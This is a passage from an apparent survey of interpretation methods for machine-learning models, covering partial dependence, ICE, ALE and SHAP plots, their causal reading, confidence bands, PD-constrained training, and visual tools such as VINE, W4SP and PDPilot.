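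Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), who propose a rival method in *NObSP*, also object that ALE accumulates numerical errors and does not extend beyond the observed range of a feature. The second objection is weaker, because a curve that stops where the data stop does not extrapolate.

### Following the model or following the data

Hooker and Mentch compared forests with the formula that generated the data. Someone who only wants to know what a forest does could object that it does use x₂ in the corners without data, so a plot that shows this is correct. Whether this is a good objection depends on what the explanation is for.

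Researchers have argued about this mainly in relation to SHAP, which has an interventional version that breaks the links between features, as PD does, and an observational version that preserves them, as the conditional average does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes the two positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, because the observational one conflates association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for risk management, because the interventional one uses predictions for cases that never occur and can give correlated features implausibly large contributions.

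Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each version suits different uses. Their example for following the model is a loan applicant who has been refused and wants to know what to change. Only features that the bank's model uses can make a difference. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each version's SHAP values and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

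The loan example is convincing, but the experiment adds little to it. In a model that is linear in log-odds, the interventional value of a feature equals the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its average. The experiment therefore measured the same quantity that the interventional version calculates.

Chen and colleagues illustrate following the data with a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to drugs. Biologists care about the genes and use the model only to find them. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by observational SHAP values recovered more of the 40, because these values share credit with correlated genes that the lasso had dropped.

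A researcher could also get this benefit by changing the model and keeping the interventional explanation. Chen and colleagues note that an elastic net, a linear model that biologists already favour for this work, spreads its weights over correlated genes by itself.

The observational version can give credit to a feature the model never uses, which is its most disputed property. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it still received credit because it is correlated with the inputs. For the rejected loan applicant, this would be an error. For an auditor, it could be a clue that a model uses other features as a stand-in for a sensitive one that its developers left out, although simpler checks for correlation can also reveal this.

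Auditors also need to know that people can make PD plots mislead deliberately.

ALE meets the main demand of each side, because it gives no effect to a feature that the model ignores and mostly stays close to real cases. But it does not describe what happens when a case moves far from where it started, which is sometimes what matters. If a landlord adds two storeys to a building without a lift, the model will have to predict rents for high flats without one. An ICE curve shows those predictions, and the missing dots are a warning not to trust them.

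### Rebuilding a model from its curves

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026) tests how well explanations reproduce a model's predictions on real cases. For each case, it reads every feature's centred curve at the case's own value and adds these readings to the model's average prediction. The score is R², the share of the variance in the model's predictions that these sums account for on new data.

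For the four flats, the PD curves add or subtract 120 euros for area, 60 for lift and nothing for floor. The sums are 370, 490, 610 and 730 euros, compared with actual predictions of 380, 480, 600 and 740. The score is 0.994 even though the curve for floor is flat, so a high score does not mean that every curve is informative.

The researchers prove that if the features are independent, no other set of one-feature curves can beat the PD curves on this measure. PD then equals the conditional average, and the PD curves leave out only pure interaction, which averages zero at every value of any single feature, so no one-feature curve can capture any of it. The proof does not apply when features depend on one another.

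To include SHAP, the researchers turned its values into curves by averaging them over cases with similar values of the feature. SHAP scored below PD on all five simulated datasets with independent features, by 0.005 on average. It scored above PD on 12 of the 13 real datasets, and its average across all 13 was 0.798, compared with 0.702 for PD. ALE scored 0.713, too close to PD for the study to distinguish them. The researchers suggest that avoiding extrapolation helps ALE and interactions hurt it, but they did not test this.

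Rescaling each curve by its best-fitting weight removes most of SHAP's lead, raising PD to 0.805 and SHAP to 0.823. Many of the PD curves apparently had useful shapes but the wrong scale.

The improvement from these weights should be zero when features are independent, so the researchers used it to study the effect of correlation. They simulated data with eight features and measured how much the weights improved the PD score, in per cent:

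| Correlation | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 to +0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.3 to +0.3 | −0.4 to +0.1 |
| 0.30 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| 0.60 | +4.8 | +4.1 | +18.0 | +7.2 |
| 0.85 | +7.1 | +3.9 | +59.0 | +38.0 |

At a correlation of 0.85, the unweighted PD curves still reproduced the two tree models well, with scores of 0.885 and 0.905. They scored only 0.541 for the neural network and 0.623 for the support vector machine, both of which make smooth predictions. A likely reason is that a tree can only return values from its leaves, while a smooth model's predictions can become very high or very low where there are no data. The researchers proposed this explanation but did not test it.

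The table shows that correlation damages PD curves, but it does not compare them with SHAP at each level of correlation. The claim that dependence between features explains SHAP's lead therefore relies on comparing simulated datasets with real ones, which may differ in other ways. The researchers also estimate that leaving the curves unweighted makes them only 1 to 2 per cent worse at the correlations typical of real datasets. Their own results suggest a larger effect, since the weights improved the PD score on the real datasets by about 15 per cent.

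The averages also leave out PD's worst failure. The researchers excluded the magic_telescope dataset because one result from it dominated every average. In that result, the PD curves of a support vector machine reproduced the model's predictions far worse than a constant would have. The researchers acknowledge that this exclusion removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

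## From the model to the world: causal claims and statistical uncertainty

Even where data are plentiful, a rising PD curve does not establish that raising the feature would raise the outcome. The curve is computed by overwriting one column of a table and leaving the others unchanged, whereas a doctor who lowers a patient's blood pressure may change other things too. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, asked when overwriting the column gives the same result as changing the feature in the world. They began by noting that Friedman's PD formula happens to be identical to one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment.

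### The back-door formula

Pearl writes do(X_S = v) when someone sets a feature to v, as opposed to merely observing that it is v. The average outcome Y after this intervention is

E[Y | do(X_S = v)] = ∫ E[Y | X_S = v, X_C = x_C] p(x_C) dx_C

If a model predicts the average outcome accurately, f(v, x_C) equals the expectation inside the integral, and the right-hand side is PD(v). The formula averages over the same mix of cases at every v, much as random assignment gives the groups in a trial a similar mix of patients.

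The formula is valid only under what Pearl calls the back-door criterion. Draw the variables as a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A back-door path is a route between the feature and the outcome that has an arrow pointing into the feature, usually because the two share a cause. A causal reading of a PD curve then needs three premises:

1. The model is close to the true average outcome.
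2. The features held fixed block every back-door path.
3. None of the features held fixed is a consequence of the feature studied.

*Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"* (Zhao, 2024) adds a requirement called overlap, which means that each value of the feature must occur alongside each combination of the other features' values. Without overlap, the model has to extrapolate.

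### How the premises fail

The first premise, that the model is close to the truth, can fail even if we grant the causal assumptions. Zhao and Hastie predicted the fuel economy of 398 car models from seven features, including acceleration. They assumed that acceleration depends on features such as weight and horsepower but does not affect them. The PD curves of three tree-based models all showed a small effect of acceleration, but their trends differed, so the curves cannot all be close to the truth.

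The second premise fails if a shared cause is missing from the table. In Zhao and Hastie's models of Boston house prices, predicted prices hardly changed with the concentration of nitrogen oxides until it reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where they dropped. If the most polluted districts were also the noisiest, the effect of noise would appear as an effect of pollution, because the table has no column for noise. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal.

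Adding columns can also cause the problem. In the earlier suppressor example, the PD for the disturbance x₂ falls by one for each unit increase in x₂, although x₂ has no effect on the signal. Because x₁ is the sum of the signal and the disturbance, among cases with the same x₁, those with a larger disturbance have a smaller signal. Holding x₁ fixed therefore links two unrelated quantities. A shared effect like x₁ is called a collider.

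If the outcome causes the feature, no choice of columns will make the plot show the feature's effect on the outcome. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how long they studied. The estimate rises with the grade, but giving a student a few more points will not change how long they studied.

The third premise fails for distance to Boston's employment centres. In the raw data, house prices rise with distance. In a random forest's ICE plot, prices fall with distance, mainly very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie suggest that central districts may have more crime, which lowers prices. The ICE curves hold crime fixed, so they leave out any effect of location that works through crime. They could accurately show what buyers would pay to live closer to the centre in an otherwise identical district while misrepresenting the total effect of location.

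One remedy is to train the model without the consequences, using only the chosen feature and enough others to block the back-door paths. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* calls such a group of features an "adjustment set" and finds it from a known causal diagram.

The asthma patients from earlier are a subtler case. Because asthma led to more intensive care, a curve that shows a lower risk could accurately reflect asthma's total effect under the hospital's existing policy. Using that curve to change the policy could still be dangerous.

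### Letting the other features respond

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, keep the consequences in the model but let them change. Their method needs a second, causal model with equations for how the features affect one another. For each case and each grid value, it works as follows:

1. Compare the case's recorded values with the causal equations to find its individual deviations.
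2. Set the chosen feature to the grid value.
3. Recalculate every feature that depends on it, keeping the case's deviations.
4. Run the predictive model on the result.

The average of these curves is the total dependence curve. In their main example, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

P is spread evenly between 0 and 1.5. Suppose a predictive model has learned the salary equation exactly, so f = F − P². One case has P = 1 and F = 2.1, so its predicted salary is 1.1. Its funding is 0.1 more than the funding equation gives. If P rises to 1.5, the ICE curve keeps F at 2.1, and the prediction falls to 2.1 − 2.25 = −0.15. The causal method recalculates F as 6.75 + 0.1 = 6.85, and the prediction rises to 6.85 − 2.25 = 4.6.

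The averages over all cases differ in the same way:

| Parental income | PD, funding as recorded | Total dependence, funding responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.56 | 4.5 |

Both columns are correct. The PD applies if income rises while someone holds school funding fixed, and the total dependence applies if funding can change in response.

Loftus and colleagues prove that PD and ICE plots always show this direct effect on the model's prediction, whatever the causal relationships between the features. The proof does not cover effects on the real outcome. When they trained a random forest on the salary data, its PD curve rose with parental income, although the true direct effect is negative. This is probably because income almost determines funding in these data, so part of the effect of funding appeared in the forest's predictions as an effect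 of income.

The choice of plot also matters on real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on protein measurements from human cells and took the causal diagram from published biology. The total dependence curve showed the protein p44/42 rising as another protein, PKA, increased, while the PD, ALE and SHAP plots all showed an overall decrease. A biologist planning an experiment on PKA would get opposite predictions depending on which plot they used.

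However, the analyst has to supply the causal model, and data alone may not be enough to find it. Zhao gives an example with two features that are each +1 or −1 at random, and a model that outputs x₂ and ignores x₁. If x₂ does not depend on x₁, changing x₁ never affects the prediction. If x₂ is instead the product of x₁ and a hidden random sign, changing x₁ reverses every prediction. The two features have the same joint distribution in both cases.

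Analysts who are unsure of the causal model can compare several. Loftus and colleagues drew curves for the salary example under a range of models, from one in which income affects funding to one in which it doesn't. A mistaken causal model can still produce a misleading plot, and so can a poor predictive model. In another of their simulations, the total effect of X on the outcome depended on X² and X⁶, but the total dependence curve looked cubic because it correctly described a linear regression that was itself wrong.

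### The curve as an estimate

A PD curve is also uncertain for a reason unrelated to causation: a different sample of data would have produced a different curve. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, treat the curve as an estimate of a true PD, which is the result of applying the PD formula to the true average outcome for each combination of features. An estimated curve can miss the true one for three reasons:

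- **Model bias.** The algorithm is wrong on average over many training samples, for instance because it fits straight lines to a curved relationship.
- **Variance.** Each training sample produces a somewhat different model.
- **Monte Carlo error.** The average uses a limited number of rows instead of the whole population.

For the first two, the expected squared error at v splits into

E[(PD_true(v) − PD_model(v))²] = (PD_true(v) − E[PD_model(v)])² + Var[PD_model(v)]

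where the expectation is over models trained on different samples. Monte Carlo error comes on top.

With a single fitted model, an analyst can calculate a 95 per cent confidence band from the spread of the ICE curves:

PD(v) ± t · √[ Σᵢ (ICEᵢ(v) − PD(v))² / (n(n − 1)) ]

Here t comes from the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With the area set to 50 square metres, the predictions for the four flats are 380, 480, 360 and 500 euros, so the band is 430 ± 112 euros.

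This band covers only Monte Carlo error. With 10,000 similar flats it would be about 2 euros wide, but a model trained on other flats might still add 7 or 9 euros per square metre instead of 8. We also learn little about the curve's shape from the band for four flats. It is wide because the flats differ in floor and lift access, but every ICE curve rises by exactly 240 euros between 50 and 80 square metres.

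### Bands from refitted models

To include the variance between models, Molnar and colleagues train the algorithm repeatedly:

1. Draw a random training sample from the data, for example 63.2 per cent of the rows.
2. Fit a model and compute its PD curve on the remaining rows.
3. Repeat this about 15 times and average the curves.
4. At each v, calculate the variance s² of the m curves and draw the band at the average ± t · √[(1/m + c) · s²], with m − 1 degrees of freedom for t.

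The correction c is the number of test rows divided by the number of training rows. It compensates for overlap between the training samples, which makes the refitted curves more alike than curves fitted to fresh data would be. With 15 refits and the split above, 1/m is 0.07 and c is 0.58, so the correction makes the band about three times as wide.

Molnar and colleagues tested the bands on simulated data with linear models, decision trees and random forests, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. A 95 per cent band should contain its target 95 per cent of the time. The actual coverage was:

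| Training data for the refits | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data each time | 95% | not needed |
| Bootstrap (drawn with replacement) | 38–59% | 86–98% |
| Subsampling (drawn without replacement) | 33–51% | 80–95% |

The correction was a large improvement, but many of the bands were still too narrow. Adding more refits made the bands even narrower and the coverage worse, because the refits reuse the same data, so the researchers settled on 10 to 20 refits as a compromise.

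They also compared their method with bands calculated from one model's estimate of its uncertainty. These bands include variance between models but leave out Monte Carlo error. For a correctly specified linear model, these bands covered the target 34 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the refitted bands. For a Gaussian process, a flexible model that estimates its own uncertainty, coverage was 66 to 71 per cent, compared with 95 to 97 per cent for the refitted bands.

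The coverage figures in the table are for the average curve that an algorithm would produce over many samples, not for the true PD. If the algorithm is biased, the band can be narrow and reliably centred on the wrong curve. Many successful algorithms are somewhat biased because this reduces their variance. Comparing different algorithms can reveal bias that refitting one of them can't, as with the three car models that gave different results for acceleration.

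Refitting the model can also keep an analyst from interpreting a feature of the curve that is mostly noise. Molnar and colleagues trained a random forest on 918 patients to predict heart disease and plotted the conditional average for age. The curve from a single model had a bump at around 50. Averaging over 15 refits smoothed the bump and widened the band around the curve. Both curves showed an increase in risk at around 55.

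### Advice for clinical readers

In the handbook chapter *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024) warn that accurate prediction does not by itself help researchers understand diseases or identify risk factors, so they introduce interpretation methods for this purpose. These methods can suggest risk factors, but researchers still need the back-door conditions to hold before they can use the results to conclude that changing one would help a patient.

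The 2026 primer by Padmanabhan and colleagues is more explicit about wording. It says a PD or ICE plot means that, with the other inputs equal, a higher value of the feature is associated with a higher or lower prediction, and it compares reading the plot to reading a risk calculator. It tells readers to stay within the range of the observed data, to avoid PD plots when a dataset is too small for reliable averages, and not to use them for causal questions. It warns that differences between patients' ICE curves may come from noise or overfitting.

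In the primer's heart disease model, predicted risk rises steeply once ST depression, a measurement from a heart trace during exercise, exceeds 2 millimetres. ST depression is a sign that the heart muscle is short of blood, so it is largely a result of the disease. As with the grades and study hours, changing the measurement would not change its cause. The curve can still help a doctor estimate who is ill.

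Padmanabhan and colleagues note that the plots agree with common diagnostic patterns in cardiology, but say this does not establish clinical validity. They held out no test data because they only wanted to demonstrate the methods. Their ban on causal questions is a sensible default, though stricter than Zhao and Hastie's result requires. Even Zhao and Hastie say the plots should be used to suggest hypotheses for a careful study, not to replace one.

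### Training a network to match a known curve

Researchers sometimes know the shape of an effect before they train a model. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, published in July, use this knowledge during training. Their networks minimize

(1 − λ) · (mean squared prediction error) + λ · (mean squared gap between the network's PD and the known curve)

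where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the known curve. The researchers need not know the curve exactly. For concrete, they assumed that strength depends on the logarithm of age, and estimated the scale and height of the curve by alternately adjusting the curve and the network.

The constraint helped most when data were scarce. In a simulation with correlated features, constrained networks trained on 50 cases predicted about as well as, or better than, unconstrained ones trained on 300. The constraint made little difference when the researchers trained networks on 150 or 300 cases from the middle of the feature's range and tested them within that range. On data about concrete, the constraint reduced errors most with the smallest training sets and stopped helping once there was enough data.

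Outside the training range, the result depended on where they applied the constraint. They trained networks on concrete no more than 15 days old and tested them on older concrete. Matching the logarithmic curve at evenly spaced ages over the full range kept errors close to those of networks trained on all ages. Matching it only at the ages in the training data helped little, and made predictions worse when the training set was small. In a similar test predicting the pH of lakes and rivers from their alkalinity, matching the curve only at observed values gave the worst predictions. The benefit outside the range therefore came from what the researchers already knew about the curve there. It would be lost if the assumed curve were badly wrong, although moderately wrong curves still helped in their tests.

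A model can match a PD curve and still get individual predictions wrong. If the PD for floor were required to be flat, both the original rent model, whose opposite effects of 20 euros per floor cancel out, and a model that ignores the floor would meet the requirement. Constraining ICE curves, which Claes and colleagues suggest for future work, would distinguish the two models. A constrained network's PD plot is also not independent evidence for the assumed shape, because the network was trained to produce it.

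## Tools for searching through many plots

A model with p features has p single-feature plots and p(p − 1)/2 pair plots, so a model with 36 features has 630 pair plots. At 12 plots to a screen, the pair plots fill 53 screens. They also take much longer to compute. With 20 grid values per feature and 1,000 rows, the 36 single-feature plots require 720,000 predictions and the pair plots require 252 million.

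According to scikit-learn, analysts usually plot only the most important features. That selection is only as good as the importance score, and the score based on PD curves misses the floor in the rent model completely. In *Automated Dependence Plots*, Inouye, Liu and colleagues (2019) objected that users had to pick out interesting plots by hand, and proposed a way to automate the choice. Their plots can also vary several features at once by following any direction through the feature space.

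### VINE: grouping the curves

To keep an ICE plot readable, Inglis and colleagues draw at most 30 randomly chosen curves by default. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, instead groups curves with similar shapes and draws one average curve per group on top of the PD curve. Each group comes with a simple rule, such as "not a working day", and the reader treats it as an exception: the PD curve applies unless a case meets the rule. For each feature, the method has three steps:

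1. Calculate the slopes of every ICE curve between neighbouring grid values, and cluster the cases by these slopes.
2. For each cluster, train a decision tree with a single split to separate its members from all other cases. The split becomes the cluster's rule.
3. Merge clusters whose rules use the same feature and direction and have nearly the same threshold.

In the rent model, the rising and falling floor curves form two clusters, and a split on lift separates them perfectly. REPID starts with the rule instead of the clusters, searching for one that puts similar curves in the same group.

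Britton clusters by slope because comparing the heights of the curves produced groups that looked clearly wrong. Slopes work less well for tree-based models, whose curves move in jumps. If two curves each jump by 100 euros at neighbouring grid values, their slopes differ by as much as if the jumps were at opposite ends of the plot. Dynamic time warping, a measure that tolerates such shifts, gave convincing groups, but Britton could not find a fast enough version. Even with slopes, the method compares every pair of cases, so tables with more than 50,000 rows take at least several minutes.

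VINE's opening screen shows a small chart for each feature, placed higher if its PD curve varies more and further right if its group curves differ more from the PD curve. In a model of hourly bike rentals, working day is at the bottom right because it matters little on average but one group differs strongly from that average. Opening the chart for hour of day reveals a group for weekends and holidays without the usual rush-hour peaks. The analyst can find this group without suspecting beforehand that working days matter. GADGET, the regional method described earlier, found the same split in bike rental data.

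Britton checked the rules against the H-statistic. Depending on the dataset, 60 to 66 per cent of the rules used one of the three features that interacted most strongly with the plotted feature according to H, compared with 23 to 30 per cent if features were chosen at random. The agreement is encouraging, but H also relies on PD functions, so extrapolation could distort the results of both methods in the same way.

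### The Information Ceiling

Britton also devised the Information Ceiling test, which measures how much a display conveys about the model. It simulates a reader who tries to work out the model's prediction for a case from the plots alone. Like the 2026 comparison of PD, ALE and SHAP described earlier, the test adds readings from centred curves to the average prediction and calculates R² between these sums and the model's actual predictions.

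For each feature, the simulated reader uses the only curve in a PD plot and the case's own curve in an ICE plot. In VINE, it uses the curve of the group whose rule the case meets. If the case meets several rules, the test averages the readings from those groups' curves, and if it meets none, the test uses the PD curve.

Britton applied the test to boosted trees trained on three datasets: disease severity in 442 people with diabetes, house prices in 506 Boston districts, and 17,379 hours of bike rentals. VINE scored higher than PD on all three and higher than ICE on two. On two of the datasets, ICE was barely better than PD, which is odd because ICE gives every case its own curves. Britton suspects that extrapolation makes individual curves unstable and that VINE averages out the instabilities.

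Simple arithmetic may also be part of the explanation. An interaction between two features appears in the ICE curves for both, so adding up the readings counts it twice. Suppose the two areas, four floors and two lift values in the rent example occurred equally often in all 16 combinations. The average prediction would be 520 euros. If we centre each curve on its own average, the readings for flat D, with a predicted rent of 740 euros, are:

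| Display | Area | Floor | Lift | Sum, including 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | +120 | 0 | +60 | 700 |
| ICE | +120 | +40 | +100 | 780 |
| Floor curves grouped by lift, PD for the rest | +120 | +40 | +60 | 740 |

PD leaves out an interaction worth 40 euros and ICE counts it twice, so they are wrong by 40 euros in opposite directions. When features are independent and interact only in pairs, the two errors are equal and opposite for every case, so PD and ICE have the same R². Grouped curves can be more accurate than both if they include the interaction about once. ICE did far better than PD on the diabetes data, which does not fit this explanation. Britton suggests that correlated features might explain the difference.

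The ceiling therefore applies only to readers who add up centred curves. An ordinary ICE curve passes through the case's actual prediction, so a reader who knows the case's own value can get the exact answer from one curve. Britton also stresses that the test does not measure how easy a display is to read.

### W4SP: choosing what to compute

VINE still has to compute the ICE curves for every feature before it can arrange them. Angelini, Blasilli and colleagues (2023), in *A Visual Analytics Conceptual Framework for Explorable and Steerable Partial Dependence Analysis*, start from the cost of computing plots. Their prototype, W4SP, draws the single plots at the outset, and the user then decides which pairs and triples are worth computing. An analysis can go as follows:

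1. Sort the features by a score and inspect the single plots.
2. Check whether each average hides different groups. For a classifier that answers yes or no, W4SP sorts the ICE curves into five types: always no, always yes, one switch from no to yes, one switch from yes to no, and everything else.
3. If the average represents most cases well, keep the single plot. Otherwise, compute pair plots for that feature.
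4. Compare each pair plot with the single plot, value by value. Where they agree, the single plot is sufficient. Where they differ, go on to triples, if necessary only for that part of the feature's range.

The final result can mix levels of detail, since one feature may need only a single plot while another needs a triple plot for half of its range. Because a triple plot is hard to draw, W4SP averages it over one or two of its features and shows the result as a heatmap or a coloured strip. This average gives every grid value equal weight, even values that few cases have.

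For the comparison in step 4, W4SP uses the average absolute gap between the two plots:

gap(v) = (1/k) Σᵢ |PDⱼₖ(v, wᵢ) − PDⱼ(v)|

where w₁ to wₖ are the grid values of the second feature. After rescaling, this becomes the second feature's "influence" on the first. Angelini and colleagues interpret high influence in both directions as a strong interaction, but this can be wrong, because the gap also includes the second feature's separate effect. In the rent model, area and lift do not interact at all. Yet the average gap is 60 euros when we compare their joint PD with the curve for area, and 120 euros when we compare it with the curve for lift. The H-statistic avoids this error by subtracting both separate curves.

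In the case study, a user analyzes a classifier that predicts diabetes from eight features. A score based on the PD curves ranked number of pregnancies and blood pressure first and age last. The display then showed that the nearly flat curve for age hid three groups with different trends, covering 37.2 per cent of the people. This is a good example of what grouping can reveal, but the user then computed pairs and triples around the two top-ranked features, and the final description of the model does not include age.

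By the end, the user had computed all 8 single plots, 13 of the 28 pairs and 2 of the 56 triples. This took 2 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for computing everything. Nearly all of the saving came from the 54 skipped triples, which account for almost 99 per cent of the grid points saved. With 20 grid values per feature, a single plot has 20 grid points, a pair has 400 and a triple has 8,000.

Angelini and colleagues say the standard workflow stops at pairs. All the single and pair plots together have 11,360 grid points, about half as many as the user's selection would have if its two triples covered the full grid. W4SP therefore made it practical to compute a few triples, but did not reduce the computation needed for the standard analysis. This matters more for tables with more features, since 36 features form 7,140 triples.

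Angelini and colleagues also held two sessions with 11 researchers in machine learning and explainable AI. The participants first analysed the diabetes model with standard plots. From the single plots, 7 correctly identified the two most influential features, and the other 4 found one of the two. When they added the pair plots, only 4 reached the expected conclusions, 5 got some of them right, and 2 came to significantly different ones. Seven found the task easy with single plots, but only one did with pair plots. More than half said that excessive mental load made them less confident in their choices.

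The researchers then walked them through the W4SP analysis with prepared material. For each step, at least 9 of the 11 participants said it would have helped them at least partially, and 9 fully agreed that the new workflow was better overall. These ratings do not establish that W4SP leads to better answers, because the participants did not operate the tool and already knew the correct result. The sessions are stronger evidence that the problem exists, since even specialists working with 8 features struggled to combine single and pair plots.

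### PDPilot: ranking, filtering and highlighting

*PDPilot* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2025) combines ranking, filtering and clustering in a tool that runs inside a Jupyter notebook, where many data scientists write and run their code. The main screen is a grid of ICE plots. Users can sort the plots by importance and filter them by the feature's name, its type or the shape of its curve. They can also centre the curves, and give all plots the same vertical scale so that a small effect doesn't look as large as a big one.

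For the shape filter, the software labels each PD curve for a numerical or ordered feature as positive, negative or mixed. According to PDPilot's *API*, a tolerance between 0 and 0.5 (0.15 by default) controls how readily a curve counts as mixed. The label describes the average, so it can hide opposite effects. If three of the four flats in the rent example had lifts, the PD curve for floor would rise steadily and count as positive, although the predicted rent of the flat without a lift would fall with every floor.

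To group the ICE curves, PDPilot compares the changes between successive grid values, much as VINE does. Users can instead compare the curves after shifting them all to start at zero, which better captures the similarity between jumps at neighbouring thresholds. By default, PDPilot tries two to five clusters, so it finds at least two groups even when the curves differ only through noise. The presence of groups is therefore not evidence of an interaction.

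When the user selects a cluster in one plot, the software highlights the same cases in all the others. A screenshot on the *PDPilot* project page shows this for a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa. The user has selected a group of curves for basement area, and those houses' curves are green in every plot. Two histograms above each plot show the feature's distribution, one for all houses and one for the selected houses. If the two differ a lot, the feature may be the one that interacts with basement area. As with coloured curves, though, it may only be correlated with the feature that does.

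Kerrigan and colleagues used PDPilot to study how seven machine-learning practitioners applied ranking, filtering and clustering to a model. Watching people work can expose problems that a computed score would miss, such as a control that nobody uses or a cluster that people misread. But seven people are too few to measure how common such problems are. If a problem affects one user in five, there is a 21 per cent chance that none of the seven will encounter it.

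### Testing whether a tool helps people search

The evidence for VINE is easy to repeat and covers thousands of cases, but it comes from a simulated reader that doesn't get tired, misread axes or overlook plots. The W4SP case study includes the decisions a person has to make during the analysis, although the tool's developers chose the dataset and how to explore it. In an observational study, real users make their own decisions, but without a comparison group the study cannot show that they would have done worse with an ordinary list of plots.

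A more direct test would use simulated data with known interactions and ask some people to find them with the tool and others without it. Researchers could then record the interactions found, the false alarms and the time taken. Angelini and colleagues had already measured how often people answered correctly with standard plots, so they could have repeated this with W4SP on a second dataset.

### When the most striking curve is an extrapolation

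Search tools favour curves that vary a lot or differ from the average, and extrapolation can cause both. Suppose we change the rent model so that it predicts 200 euros less for any flat on the fourth floor or above without a lift. The predictions for the four flats stay the same. But the PD for floor is now 520 euros on floors 1 and 2 and 420 on floors 4 and 5, and its importance score rises from 0 to 58. The score for lift rises from 30 to 55. A tool that sorts by this score would move floor from last place to second, ahead of lift, only because of predictions for flats that do not exist.

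The Information Ceiling test would not detect the change. Both PD curves are distorted, but for the four flats the distortions cancel when we add up the readings, so the sums and the R² of 0.994 are unchanged. A display can therefore score almost perfectly even when extrapolation has determined the shape of its most prominent curves.

Similar cases occurred with real data. In an early version of VINE, the bike model had a group of spring days whose predicted rentals were much lower from July to December. No spring day falls in those months, so the model had no data to learn this from. Britton also presents a sharp peak in predicted rentals on warm winter days as a business opportunity that the PD curve would have hidden. Winter days of around 70 degrees Fahrenheit are probably rare in the data, so it would be sensible to count them before acting on the peak.

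In the W4SP case study, glucose appeared to have a strong influence in a small area of the plot for pregnancies and blood pressure, and insulin appeared to have one in a wider area. The user did not check how the data were distributed over this plot until the last phase. Most of the area below the main diagonal had little or no data, which left less than 10 per cent of the plot worth investigating.

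A histogram of the selected group is more useful for preventing this than a histogram of all the cases. In the rent example, the group's histogram would show that the flats without a lift are all on floors 1 and 2. A histogram of all the flats would show two on the upper floors, so users would not see the problem. PDPilot and W4SP can both show a histogram for a group. W4SP also uses a half-circle to mark values with very few cases, so that users can tell them apart from values with none.

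Dealing with extrapolation before ranking would be safer, since users may never reach the plots further down the list. For pairs of features, an analyst can use the pdp package, described on R-universe, to restrict the grid to the region that contains data, and then compute the scores only there. Ranking features by their ALE curves would also help in the rent example. The ALE curve for floor does not change when the model lowers its predictions for high flats without a lift, because the calculation never moves flats A and C above the second floor.

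Removing all extrapolation would hide some useful warnings, though. Inouye and colleagues include a model's behaviour outside its training data among the things their method can search for. Britton suggests that a data scientist who sees predictions for inputs that combine spring with December could add a check for impossible entries or drop one of the two overlapping features. A tool could keep two lists, one ranked only on combinations that the data support and the other on the rest.

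## Changing one case and watching the prediction

Some tools start with a single case instead of plots of a whole dataset. The user changes one of its values, such as the floor a flat is on, and the program runs the model again and displays the new prediction. People often call this what-if analysis.

### Tracing an ICE curve by hand

When the user sets one feature of case i to v and leaves the others unchanged, the new prediction is f(v, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾). This is one point on the case's ICE curve, so moving a slider through the feature's range traces the whole curve. Flat A in the rent model has 50 square metres, is on the first floor and has no lift. Moving its floor slider from 1 to 5 gives predicted rents of 380, 360, 340, 320 and 300 euros.

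A static ICE plot shows all five numbers at once, next to the curves of the other flats, so it is the better display for a single feature. Editing, however, lets the user change a second feature as well. Once flat A has a lift, its floor slider traces a different curve, which rises from 420 to 500 euros. Edits can reach any combination of values, but ten features with five values each have almost 10 million combinations, so users find an interaction only if they happen to try the right ones.

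The order of the edits can also mislead. Adding a lift to flat A raises the prediction by 200 euros if the user has already moved the flat to the fifth floor, but by only 40 if the user adds the lift first. SHAP averages a feature's effect over all possible orders, while a user moving sliders sees the effect for only one order.

Editing a case has the same limits as the curve it traces. The data contain no fifth-floor flat without a lift, but a slider alone doesn't show that the prediction of 300 euros is less reliable than the 380 for the real flat. The other features stay fixed, even if they would change too in reality. A user who has edited only flat A also can't tell that the floor has the opposite effect for half of the flats.

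### Colour strips and suggested changes

*Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) presented Prospector, which shows users how an edit would change the prediction before they make it. It lists a patient's features as horizontal bars. A circular label on each bar marks the patient's own value, and the colour along the bar shows the predicted risk at every other value. Each bar is therefore an ICE curve drawn as a colour strip, although the paper calls it a partial dependence bar. Users can drag the label to a new value, and the prediction updates as they drag.

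Medical records can have thousands of features, so the order of the bars matters. Users can sort the bars by the model's weights, by a score of how much each feature matters for this patient, or by "impactful changes". With the last option, a white circle on each bar marks a suggested new value. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) shows these suggestions for a high-risk patient whose predicted risk the user wants to lower.

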